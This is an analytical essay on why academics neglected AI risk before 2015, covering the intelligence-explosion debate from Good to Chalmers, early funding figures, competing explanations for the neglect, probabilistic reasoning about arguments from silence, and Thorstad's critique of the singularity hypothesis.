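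More open editors, better data and public demand could each have contributed to the increase. There is some indirect evidence that better data helped. Much of the economic research on climate change since the early 1990s links weather records to economic and social outcomes. One study compared monthly weather with crime rates across the United States over 30 years and used the result to predict how higher temperatures would affect crime. Such work has the hardness economists value, which may have made climate change easier to publish on even if no editor became more open to it. Demand probably played a part too, since Economics Observatory credits it with the creation of a specialist journal, *Climate Change Economics*.

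To separate these causes, researchers would need the journals' submission records as well as their published articles. If editors became more welcoming, they should have accepted a larger share of the climate papers they received. If data or public demand drove the change, economists should have submitted more climate papers, even if the acceptance rate stayed the same. Welcoming editors would also attract more submissions over time, so researchers would need to check whether the acceptance rate or the number of submissions rose first.

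### A case chosen with hindsight

Oswald, Stern and Goodall chose climate change because they already knew it was serious. Their counts show that the leading journals of several disciplines can give very little space to a real and important problem for decades. The counts do not measure how often a neglected problem turns out to be real, because nobody writes a similar complaint about a topic the same journals ignored that came to nothing. For a fair estimate, someone who did not know what became of the topics would first have to list those missing from the leading journals in, say, 1980.

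Climate change also had advantages that many neglected questions lack. Natural scientists had done much of the work to establish that it existed, and environmental economists had their own journals for discussing its costs. An outsider who questioned the top five economics journals' neglect of the topic could have found hundreds of articles in the next tier of journals.

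## Do these mechanisms explain the neglect of AI risk before 2015?

Leading journals published little climate economics, but climate economists at least had journals of their own. Researchers interested in AI risk had none. In 2014, nearly fifty years after the central argument appeared in print, two organisations accounted for almost all spending explicitly on the problem. The incentives described so far could explain this neglect, but AI researchers might also have considered the danger and judged it remote, or decided that nobody could usefully study it yet.

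### The record from 1965 to 2015

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, which could do the same, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and later writers often call it the singularity. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) describes Good as an eminent academic whose article was nevertheless "largely unappreciated at the time".

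Academics' reactions to the idea of an intelligence explosion are the best available evidence of how they regarded AI risk before 2015, because much of the debate was about such an explosion. This evidence is indirect, since an explosion might turn out well and AI could conceivably cause a catastrophe without one.

Some AI researchers discussed the danger early. In June 1972 Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University and was a close friend of Good's, met nine other men, most of them AI researchers, at a villa on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, reconstructs the meeting from archives. Michie included Good's paper among the texts he chose for the meeting. The participants considered that people might lose control of systems too complex to understand, and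 that countries might compete ruthlessly to develop machine intelligence. They then signed a statement that called for no action, because the technology needed more time to develop.

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, published by AAAI, lists 25 members, including well-known researchers such as Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, by the panel's two chairs (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale.

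A year later Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, published his article on the singularity. He thought philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers ought to have found the idea very interesting, but in a footnote he named only four academics who had discussed it. He suggested that its "highly speculative flavor" might have caused "academic resistance". The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* later published 26 commentaries on the article.

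Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and thousands of people signed it, including both chairs of the AAAI panel. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) reports that the institute began with a $10 million donation from Elon Musk. In July 2015 the institute announced grants to 37 research teams, chosen from almost 300 applicants.

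*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) gives a rough idea of how small the field was by estimating the spending of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce the risk from machines more intelligent than people. It was a guest post on the website of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI.

| Spending, millions of dollars | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research in non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
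| Technical research in companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Technical research in universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| Ethics, outreach and other | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

Nearly all of the 2014 money went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent non-profit, and to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The university row shows zero that year because Bostrom's institute worked mainly on strategy. The estimates also leave out computer scientists who worked on related problems, such as proving that a program will behave as intended, for reasons other than AI risk. They therefore understate the amount of relevant research, but they show how few people said they were working on AI risk.

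AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* reports that the US National Science Foundation spent $194.6 million on information and intelligent systems in 2015. Worldwide spending on AI risk that year was less than 2 per cent of that amount.

### Four explanations and their predictions

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, looks for the root causes of doubts about AI risk, draws parallels with other kinds of scientific scepticism and proposes ways to reduce those doubts. This is reasonable for someone already convinced of the risk, but it does not test whether the doubters had good reasons. A fairer approach is to ask what we would expect to see if each explanation of the neglect were true.

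| Explanation | People free of academic incentives would | Sceptics would say | Attention would rise with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives kept researchers away | Take up the question early | Little against the question itself | Money and jobs |
| Experts judged the risk remote | Leave it alone | The scenario is very unlikely, and here is why | Evidence that changes the estimate |
| Failed promises had made talk of human-level AI disreputable | Take it up if their reputation was secure | This is science fiction | Respected advocates |
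| No useful work was possible yet | Wait | It is too early | Systems that researchers could study |

These explanations can all be partly true, and one can lead to another. For example, a researcher who fears for her grant may find it convenient to say that a question is premature.

### What people with secure positions did

Some people with little to fear did take up the question. Douglas Hofstadter, already famous for his books on minds and machines, organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. Chalmers had been thinking about an intelligence explosion since he was a graduate student in Hofstadter's laboratory in the early 1990s, but he wrote his article only after he was invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit, when he was already an eminent professor. He was evidently not afraid of being associated with the idea earlier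 in his career, since he had defended it on Australian television in 1996.

Michie better illustrates what an established scientist could and couldn't do. After the meeting at Lake Como, he asked for £4,000 for a two-year study with the same group. He then tried to arrange a second conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find enough money or participants. Lord Balfour, a banker and the only member of the group from outside computing, warned him that the others had shown "rather little support" for continuing. Michie's standing protected him but did not attract colleagues, so he was in much the same position as the first person to enter a field below its entry threshold.

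That leaves open why the others would not join him. Several were also established researchers, and the sum was small. The AAAI panel raises the same difficulty, because its members were leading researchers and the association's president had asked them to think about the subject. If only fear for their careers had kept them away, they could have used the panel to say that the risk deserved a research programme. They recommended some research but were mostly unworried.

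However, job security does not remove every incentive, because a whole field can lose money if the public becomes frightened of it. The panel wanted to educate people outside the field about AI's promise, which was in all its members' interest whatever they believed about the risk.

Company laboratories are also evidence that academic incentives don't fully explain the neglect. Their researchers don't face tenure committees or grant panels, yet the spending estimates include no company spending for 2014. Companies may have had commercial reasons to avoid the subject, but those are different from the mechanisms in universities.

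Private donors, who don't need reviewers to agree with them, behaved most like people released from academic incentives. They supported MIRI when hardly any university did comparable work. But they are a biased sample, since wealthy people who considered the risk and thought it negligible made no donations and so aren't counted. The donations show that such work could be supported without peer review, but not that most academics would have chosen it if they had been equally free.

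### The reasons sceptics gave

Horvitz and Selman reported that the panel's subgroup on long-term concerns had reviewed earlier writing about the intelligence explosion. The subgroup suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and sharing the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort". The interim report did not give those reasons. The closest it came was a remark that AI scientists openly described progress as somewhat disappointing.

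The panel was also less united than its summary suggests. Some members wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion more precisely to better estimate its likelihood. David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup, wrote in an email that many people had supported the wording about comfort, but that he would not dismiss an AI chain reaction within the next few decades. He added that he was trying his hardest to make it happen.

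The commentaries on Chalmers's article contain much fuller arguments. Chalmers's response, *The Singularity: A Reply*, sorted most of the contributors by attitude. The table divides them by profession. It counts people instead of papers because two papers had two authors. It leaves out one philosopher whose attitude Chalmers did not classify.

| Attitude to a singularity | AI researchers | Philosophers | Others |
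|---|---|---|---|
| Thought it likely | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Mildly sceptical | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fully sceptical | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Six of the eight AI researchers were favourable, but they were not typical of their field. People who find a subject interesting are more likely to write about it, and one of the six was Ray Kurzweil, the best-known promoter of the singularity. The commentaries are therefore more useful for the objections they contain than as a measure of opinion.

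Chalmers thought three of the seven full sceptics engaged with his arguments in detail. One of them, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that each generation of machines might improve on the last by a smaller amount, so that intelligence would approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument stipulated a minimum improvement at each step, but accepted that someone could question whether such improvements would continue. Igor Aleksander, the other AI researcher among the full sceptics, thought existing AI showed that human-level machines were far away. He also thought building something more intelligent than ourselves would require complete knowledge of our own psychology. Three others, from outside AI, argued that machines would lack understanding, a body or a culture.

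Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, did not consider powerful AI remote. He expected past growth to continue and produce enormously greater intelligence within a few centuries. He also thought conflict between people and machines would resemble conflict between older and younger generations, which society could reduce by enforcing retirement and bequest contracts. He therefore saw little value in Chalmers's analysis. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the speed of the change. IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years, whereas Chalmers's article was about machines as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

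The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York and thought it was very bad. He objected that nobody understood the causes of intelligence well enough to extrapolate from faster computers, and that AI research had achieved little in decades. He complained that Chalmers had not defined his terms and had protected his conclusion by exempting anything that might prevent it. He also said people could unplug a machine that became dangerous. Chalmers's published article does define its terms, and it exempts only things that would stop intelligent beings from using their ability to build other intelligent beings, such as a disaster or a decision not to build them.

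Pigliucci also joked that Chalmers read too much science fiction, and complained that such talks gave philosophy a bad name. One would expect these remarks if the subject was disreputable. But he also made arguments that any philosopher might make, so his reaction was not just prejudice.

AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Asked about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

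Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked a similar question in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Their respondents put the chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity at about one in three. Müller and Bostrom had recruited many of them at conferences on the future of AI, where concern was presumably higher than usual. A more representative group, drawn from the 100 most-cited AI researchers, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 8 per cent on average. Only 29 of the 100 replied, and those interested in the question may have been more likely to do so.

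Neither poll is good enough to establish what most AI researchers thought, but the two polls make it unlikely that experts had agreed the risk was negligible. An 8 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome would normally justify some research, even if researchers' true average estimate was several times lower. The respondents may still have had a reason to leave that research to somebody else, or to a later decade.

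### Failed promises and premature questions

AI had a history of failed predictions. Good himself predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1973 the British government's scientific funding council published a critical survey of the field by the mathematician James Lighthill, and Michie's work at Edinburgh lost support. Researchers who remembered this had good reason to avoid grand claims about human-level AI, whether hopeful or alarming.

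Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, found that ordinary computer scientists had been more cautious than this history suggests. In the 1972 poll, almost nobody expected human-level machines within 20 years, and nearly three quarters of the predictions were too long-term to be proved wrong by 2015. A smaller number of prominent people made the failed promises, which may still have embarrassed the rest of the field.

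Human-level AI was much less disreputable than cold fusion, if it was disreputable at all. The AAAI's president set up a panel on its long-term risks, and an academic journal published two dozen papers on the singularity. Neither Chalmers nor Hofstadter seems to have become an outcast for his interest in the subject. A doctoral student might have suffered more for the same interest, and there would be no record of her decision to study something else. Embarrassment therefore probably deterred some researchers, but it does not explain why the panel's members, who had permission to discuss the subject, mostly set it aside.

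The most persistent reason was that researchers considered the question premature. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, said in connection with the Lake Como meeting that it was "too early to speculate". The AAAI panel likewise wanted to return attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Most of the computer scientists polled in 1972 expected human-level AI to take decades, so they could have considered the risk substantial and still done nothing about it.

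Powell argues that this reason was disingenuous in 1972. The participants speculated quite freely, and Michie asked them to predict when machines would match adult humans. She also shows that in April 1971 Michie intended to discuss only threats, such as unemployment and military dangers, but the outline written after the meeting gave roughly equal space to benefits. By then Michie knew that Lighthill's survey was about to direct money away from his kind of research.

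This is the most direct evidence that incentives affected how AI researchers talked about risk, but it concerns one scientist at one time, and Powell says only that the survey "might have influenced" his priorities. McCarthy worked in the United States and, by Powell's account, had a different motive: he expected AI to help people understand the consequences of their policies. Someone with a selfish reason for calling a question premature can also be right, and in 1972 researchers had no system remotely like the ones they were worried about.

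Some useful work was possible before 2015. Chalmers wrote his article without any experiments, and little in its main argument depends on anything discovered after 1965, so philosophers could have clarified the argument decades earlier. Computer scientists could also have made some progress on control. The Lake Como group proposed research on programs that could understand other programs, and the AAAI panel wanted better methods for verifying the behaviour of complex systems. But researchers couldn't have tested these ideas on machines with the relevant abilities. Reviewers would have had little to check, which would have limited the work that academics value most.

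### What changed around 2015

About five years after the AAAI panel met, Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk, that the panel had seen a need for careful study but "no high urgency". Its members had also felt that the warnings, which came from outside AI, were too alarmist. By the time of the talk, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main reason he gave was that machine perception had started to work after more than fifty years. Neural networks had succeeded once researchers had far more data and computing power, a success many specialists had not expected.

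Selman's account is valuable because his own incentives had hardly changed. He was a senior researcher throughout and had helped write the sceptical report. In the Müller and Bostrom poll, he similarly called recent successes "both exciting and somewhat concerning" (PT-AI, *Questionnaire Experts Comments*). His case suggests that evidence of AI's capabilities can persuade someone who was probably not swayed by money or a job. But he was describing his colleagues from memory, to an audience already interested in the risk.

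Money also had a visible effect. Nearly 300 teams applied for the Future of Life Institute's grants within months, although universities had apparently spent nothing on technical AI safety the year before. Researchers may have been willing to work on the question and lacked only the funds, or they may have relabelled existing projects. A computer scientist who already studied program verification, for example, could describe it as a contribution to AI safety without changing her opinion of the risk.

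The spending estimates cannot settle this, because they measure money and would miss a professor who began thinking about AI risk on her ordinary salary. Their timing also depends partly on the author's assumption that the institute's grantees spent nothing in 2015 and 37 per cent of their grants in 2016, which makes university research appear to start abruptly in 2016.

The effect of advocates is equally hard to separate from that of the other causes. Image recognition by neural networks improved sharply in 2012, Bostrom's book appeared in 2014, and the open letter and Musk's donation came early in 2015. *Timeline of AI safety* lists several more events in 2016, including the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described the dangers in terms of existing machine-learning methods. Any of these could have encouraged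 the next. Musk had praised Bostrom's book before he gave the money, and better AI probably helped the book find readers.

Earlier decades allow a slightly better comparison. Good, Kurzweil and Chalmers had publicised the intelligence explosion when AI was less capable, and MIRI had raised some private money, but neither the publicity nor the money had drawn in many academics. Advocacy and small donations were therefore not enough by themselves. Improved capability was not obviously enough either, since two years after the breakthrough in image recognition almost all the money was still going to two organisations. But two years is a short time for a university to respond, and nobody had offered $10 million before 2015. The record fits a combination of causes better than any single one, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

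### How large a gap the penalties could leave

The grant and pivot studies allow a rough calculation of how much ordinary academic incentives might have reduced the field. The largest grant penalty in the Australian data was a factor of about 0.72, and the publication penalty for preprints with the largest pivots was about 0.65. Someone who had to overcome both disadvantages would succeed about

0.72 × 0.65 ≈ 0.47

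times as often as a conventional researcher.

The two figures come from different countries and populations, and the penalties may overlap. Neither study covered speculative questions, for which the penalties could be larger. Multiplying the figures therefore only illustrates the scale of the effect. If 100 people would have worked on AI risk without these penalties, about 47 would remain.

Chalmers happened to suggest the same starting number, writing that if there was even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people or so should be thinking hard about it. If each researcher cost $100,000 a year, the $1.75 million spent in 2014 would have paid for 17 or 18. Many of the people working on the problem owed their jobs to donors instead of grant panels, and few worked in ordinary university departments, where the number was much closer to zero than to 47.

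Repeated penalties could do more damage. If a researcher had to overcome both disadvantages every four years, and a single failure ended her work on the question, her chance of remaining would be about 22 per cent of a conventional researcher's after two rounds and 5 per cent after four rounds, or sixteen years. In practice, researchers can often continue after one rejection, those who succeed gain a reputation that makes the next round easier, and new people join the field. Penalties of this size would therefore shrink a field considerably but probably not eliminate it.

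With an entry threshold, a moderate penalty could make the difference between a small field and none. In the earlier illustration with invented numbers, a field of five researchers sustained itself but a field of four was unstable. If twelve people were willing to study AI risk, a factor of 0.47 would leave between five and six, enough for a lasting field. If eight were willing, it would leave fewer than four, and each of them would do better to return to an established topic. Michie's failed attempts to bring his group back together are consistent with this, but also with his colleagues simply finding the question uninteresting.

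A shared belief that the question was premature could have had an even larger effect. If 95 out of 100 potential researchers held it, only five would be left before any reviewer saw a proposal, and the penalties would reduce them to two or three. The polls cannot show whether the real proportion was close to 95 per cent, because respondents were asked about the risk and not about whether anyone should be working on it. But AI researchers gave this reason, or something close to it, in both 1972 and 2009, and it would have influenced tenured professors and company researchers as well as people looking for jobs.

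Incentives therefore plausibly explain why so few academics persisted with AI risk, but they do not explain well why secure and well-informed researchers did not start. The belief that dangerous systems were too distant to study better explains those researchers' choices, and it also fits Selman's description of what changed. The weakest explanation is that experts had agreed the risk was negligible, since the polls show they were divided and several of the published sceptics had other objections.

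### From a few institutes to an academic subject

AI risk has since become an ordinary, if still contested, academic subject. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* lists institutes at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley that the hypothesis has influenced, as well as non-profits and the AI company Anthropic. Oxford closed one of these, the Future of Humanity Institute, in 2024. The wider literature on existential and global catastrophic risk, which Jehn and colleagues surveyed in 2025, has also grown, though much of it is about dangers other than AI.

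Private money paid for much of this expansion. Cremer and Kemp calculated that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by a Facebook co-founder and his wife, had awarded $196 million in grants on potential risks from AI by December 2021. That is more than a hundred times the total for 2014, although it covers several years and not all of it concerned existential risk. University researchers who win such grants can avoid the ordinary funding panels, but they still need departments to employ them.

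By 2016 companies had overtaken universities in estimated spending on technical AI safety, with about 34 per cent of the total compared with 26 per cent. Spending overstates the companies' share of researchers, because the estimates assumed that each company researcher cost $300,000 a year. The largest company group, at Google DeepMind, had only three or four full-time researchers at the end of 2016. Even so, much of the new work was beginning where tenure committees and disciplinary journals have little influence.

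Sceptics have also begun to publish the kind of argument that the AAAI panel left unpublished. Thorstad contends that an intelligence explosion would require a long period of accelerating growth, but that most research becomes harder as people use up the easier ideas. Between 1971 and 2014, for example, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. Supporters of the singularity hypothesis now have a detailed argument to respond to, and they can dispute whether machines that do their own research would face the same decline.

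## How much evidence neglect provides

Someone who looked for academic work on AI risk in 2010 would have found very little. They might have concluded that the danger was probably imaginary, because experts would surely have written about a real one. Historians call this an argument from silence. Such an argument can be nearly conclusive or nearly worthless, depending on how likely experts would have been to write about the danger if it had been real.

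### When silence is informative

If a stranger tells you that the prime minister resigned yesterday, and you have heard nothing else about it, you can safely assume the stranger is wrong. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examined this kind of reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists the five conditions under which he considers it reliable. There must be a source of news about such events, it must cover them reliably, and it must have had time to discover and report this one. It must also not have reported it, and you must be someone who would have heard if it had.

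Before 2015 hardly anyone had the job of finding out whether AI might cause a catastrophe, whereas reporters follow prime ministers full time. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, extends Goldberg's idea to objections. A layperson may sometimes assume that if an objection to the experts' view were any good, the experts would already have dealt with it. This requires experts to address the objections that deserve it and to change their minds when an objection is good enough, and it requires the public to hear about the change. Levy thinks people can rely on this for the broad outlines of subjects that matter to public policy, but not for esoteric subjects. For example, if scientists revised the date of the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini, most people would never know. AI risk was esoteric in 2010, so a layperson could not assume that they would have heard about a few worried specialists.

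Historians face a similar problem when an old text fails to mention an event. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* describes three questions that the philosopher Timothy McGrew would ask. If the event happened, how likely is it that the author noticed it, that he recorded it if he noticed, and that the record survived? The product of the three answers is the chance that we would have a record if the event happened. If each answer is 0.9, that chance is 0.73, and a historian who started out 50 per cent confident that the event did not happen should become 79 per cent confident. If each is 0.67, the chance is 0.30, and she should become only 59 per cent confident. These figures assume that no record would exist if the event had not happened.

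Second-hand silence is usually weaker evidence. Milstead's main example is Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic of orthodox Christianity. Cassels argued that the second-century bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius never reports that Papias mentioned them. This argument works only if both men were likely to notice and record the relevant facts and both records were likely to survive, which makes six steps instead of three. With a probability of 0.6 at every step, Eusebius's silence would raise a historian's confidence that Papias did not know these Gospels from 50 per cent to about 51. Someone who relied on a textbook for what AI researchers thought of the danger was in a similar position, because the textbook's author might not have known.

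Silence about a scientific claim counts against it to the extent that a competent researcher would have investigated it, found the truth and reported it. Academic incentives can interfere at each step. Researchers who need credit, grants and permanent posts have less reason to investigate. Specialists who understand only part of a cross-disciplinary question may investigate it and miss the answer. A researcher who does find the answer may be unable to publish it if journals consider the subject too speculative or outside their field.

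The strength of the evidence also depends on how thorough the search was. Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, uses a model from the philosopher Elliott Sober to explain why archaeologists accept arguments from silence that palaeontologists would distrust. Suppose an inhabited site always contains traces of its inhabitants, and an uninhabited site has a 10 per cent chance of containing stray ones. If excavators detect existing traces 80 per cent of the time, they will find nothing at 20 per cent of inhabited sites and 92 per cent of uninhabited ones. Finding nothing is then 4.6 times as likely if the site was uninhabited. If they detect existing traces only 10 per cent of the time, finding nothing is just 1.1 times as likely if the site was uninhabited.

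At Et-Tell, a mound generally identified with the biblical city of Ai, excavators in the 1930s found remains from before and after the Middle and Late Bronze Ages but almost nothing from those periods. This persuaded many scholars that the Bible's account of the city's conquest was untrue. Fossils are much rarer than broken pots, so gaps in the fossil record are less informative. The coelacanth, a fish, disappears from that record 66 million years ago, but people found living ones in the twentieth century.

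A careful literature search can still produce weak evidence. Even if it finds every paper published on a danger, it cannot make up for research that was never done.

However, weak evidence is still evidence. Brewer (2024), in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, notes that scientists who study the distant past argue from missing evidence even when they had little reason to expect any. But Wallach summarises Michael Strevens's concern that scientists may disagree about how likely a trace was to survive, and will then disagree about what its absence means. This is a serious problem for neglected questions, because nobody has measured how likely academics were to investigate AI risk.

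### Putting numbers on neglect

Let c be the chance that competent people examined a claimed risk and were able to publish what they found. If nobody did, the question stays neglected whether or not the risk is serious. If somebody did, suppose the question is still neglected 20 per cent of the time when the risk is serious and 80 per cent when it is not. People who find a serious risk will usually write about it and attract others, but they may misjudge it or fail to interest anyone. People who find nothing will usually drop the subject, though some will publish a rebuttal, which counts as attention. These percentages and the values of c below are illustrative.

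The chance of neglect is therefore

if the risk is serious: (1 − c) + 0.2c = 1 − 0.8c

if it is not: (1 − c) + 0.8c = 1 − 0.2c.

Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

(1 − 0.8c)/(1 − 0.2c).

A ratio of 1 means that neglect is not evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 means that it is evidence against the risk. If c is 0.5, the ratio is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. Someone who gave the risk a 10 per cent chance before learning of the neglect had odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives 0.074, a probability of 6.9 per cent.

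| c | Chance of neglect if serious | Chance of neglect if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of serious risk, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 98% | 0.94 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 2.7% |

Even if competent people certainly examined the risk, its neglect lowers the estimated probability of catastrophe by less than three-quarters. A 2.7 per cent chance of catastrophe could still justify a good deal of research.

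Narrow expertise changes the 20 and 80 per cent figures rather than c, because it makes examiners worse at telling serious risks from imaginary ones. If the figures were 40 and 60 per cent, neglect with c at 0.5 would lower the probability only to 8.9 per cent. If both were 50 per cent, neglect would provide no evidence, however many people had looked.

Incentives may reduce c by less than one would expect if many people could have examined the question. Suppose that ten researchers each have a 20 per cent chance of examining it, that they decide independently, and that one examiner is enough. Then c, the chance that at least one of them examines it, is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. Applying the earlier factor of 0.47 for combined grant and pivot penalties reduces each person's chance to 9.4 per cent, but c is still 63 per cent. Neglect would then lower a 10 per cent probability to 6.0 per cent,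 compared with 3.7 per cent without the penalties.

Real researchers don't decide independently, though, because members of a discipline have similar training, depend on the same reviewers and often agree about what is worth studying. If all ten would make the same decision for the same reason, they are no more likely to examine the question than one person, and c is only 9.4 per cent.

The value of c may also depend on whether the risk is real. A real danger can produce puzzling results or minor accidents that attract researchers. If c is 0.2 when the risk is serious and 0.05 when it is not, the ratio is

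(1 − 0.8 × 0.2)/(1 − 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.84/0.99 ≈ 0.85,

and the probability falls from 10 to 8.6 per cent. With c at 0.2 in both cases it would fall to 8.9 per cent, so neglect is slightly stronger evidence if real problems attract attention.

Conversely, a company might let its researchers study a hazard only when it expects a reassuring answer, so that c is 0.05 for serious risks and 0.2 for imaginary ones. The chance of neglect is then 96 per cent in both cases, so neglect provides no evidence about whether a risk is serious. With the 20 and 80 per cent figures, this happens only if c is zero for both or if researchers are four times as likely to examine an imaginary risk as a serious one. If the imbalance were greater, neglect would be evidence that the risk is serious. Ordinary academic incentives mostly discourage work on serious and imaginary risks alike, so they weaken the evidence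 from neglect but rarely eliminate it.

### Mistakes in interpreting neglect

People who believe in a neglected risk sometimes treat a good explanation of the neglect as support for the risk. This is a mistake, because the same incentives explain the neglect of both true and false claims. If 100 of 1,000 alarming claims are true and c is 0.1, researchers will on average neglect 92 of the true claims and 882 of the false ones. About 9.4 per cent of the neglected claims are then true, compared with 10 per cent of all the claims.

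Such an explanation can, however, correct a mistaken inference. Someone who assumed that c was 0.5, and then learned that incentives had kept it to 0.1, should raise her estimate from 6.9 to 9.4 per cent, but not above the 10 per cent she started with. The economics journals' neglect of climate change shows that a neglected problem can be real, but it doesn't show that neglected problems are usually real.

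Another mistake is to count dismissals as silence. The AAAI panel discussed an intelligence explosion and reported that its members were sceptical. This is expert testimony, and its weight depends on how often such a panel would dismiss a serious risk. If it would dismiss a serious risk 40 per cent of the time and an imaginary one 90 per cent of the time, again as an illustration, its report would lower a 10 per cent probability to 4.7 per cent. The 40 per cent should be higher if the members had an interest in reassuring the public. Anyone who has counted the panel's opinion should not also count its members' failure to study the risk, because the opinion may explain the failure. People worried about AI make the reverse mistake if they cite the panel as an example of experts ignoring the question.

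The absence of a rebuttal might even count slightly in a claim's favour. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* considers people who want their audience to believe something but have to be accurate. If they say nothing, that implies they don't think it is true. AI researchers had an interest in denying that their work was dangerous, so the shortage of careful rebuttals before 2015 might be slight evidence that it was. But this reasoning applies only to people who felt some pressure to respond, and most AI researchers could ignore the question without consequence.

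A neglected argument has also had few critics. If physicists have looked for flaws in a theory for decades without finding any, its survival is evidence for it. An argument in a little-read paper can last just as long because nobody has tried to refute it, and the people who do write about it may mostly be those who found it convincing. Its supporters therefore cannot use Levy's reasoning in reverse and say that if there were a good objection, they would have heard it by now.

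Before considering the neglect, a reader should allow for the chance that the main argument for a risk is unsound. Suppose she would give the risk a 20 per cent chance if the argument is sound and 2 per cent if it is not. If she thinks a careful critic would have an even chance of refuting the argument, she should start at 11 per cent rather than 20.

Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, observes that reasoning like Goldberg's lets people dismiss surprising claims with very little debate. This saves time when experts have already done the work, but otherwise it prevents an exchange of arguments that might have exposed errors on either side.

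### Thorstad's late critique

Thorstad first published his critique of the intelligence explosion as a working paper in November 2022, 57 years after Good described the idea. Earlier critics had mostly doubted that general intelligence was a coherent concept, or that machines would match people any time soon. Thorstad sets both doubts aside for the sake of argument and asks whether the machines' intelligence would then keep growing fast enough for an explosion. McDermott had raised a similar doubt in his commentary on Chalmers's article.

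The growth that supporters have in mind is extremely fast. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad discusses, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Bostrom's model uses the equation

rate of intelligence growth = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the machine. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each further unit of improvement. If optimization power is proportional to the machine's intelligence, I, and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom gets faster growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which makes the growth rate proportional to I².

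To support this assumption, Bostrom supposed that computer systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort rose enormously because semiconductor research became much less productive. He also argues that better hardware does not make computers proportionally more intelligent. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

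Chalmers argued that a more intelligent machine would be at least proportionally better at designing machines. His evidence was that the fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed: Turing designed a computer, and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the early days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. It cannot show that progress would continue through many rounds of self-improvement.

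Some of Thorstad's evidence is open to dispute. He cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But on the usual rating scale, each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about ten, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in those odds. He also calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. That may be too slow to count as an explosion, but it would leave governments little time to adapt. His critique is more convincing as an argument that Chalmers and Bostrom had not established explosive growth than as a forecast of slow growth.

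By 2026, AI systems were doing part of the work of AI research. In Bostrom's equation, this work adds to optimization power, but much of Thorstad's case is about recalcitrance, so evidence that AI does a large share of the research cannot settle this dispute. Suppose each doubling of capability takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the one before. If each doubling also doubles the available effort, the next will take 0.75 times as long and progress will accelerate. If each doubling increases the available effort by only 20 per cent, the next will take 1.25 times as long and progress will slow.

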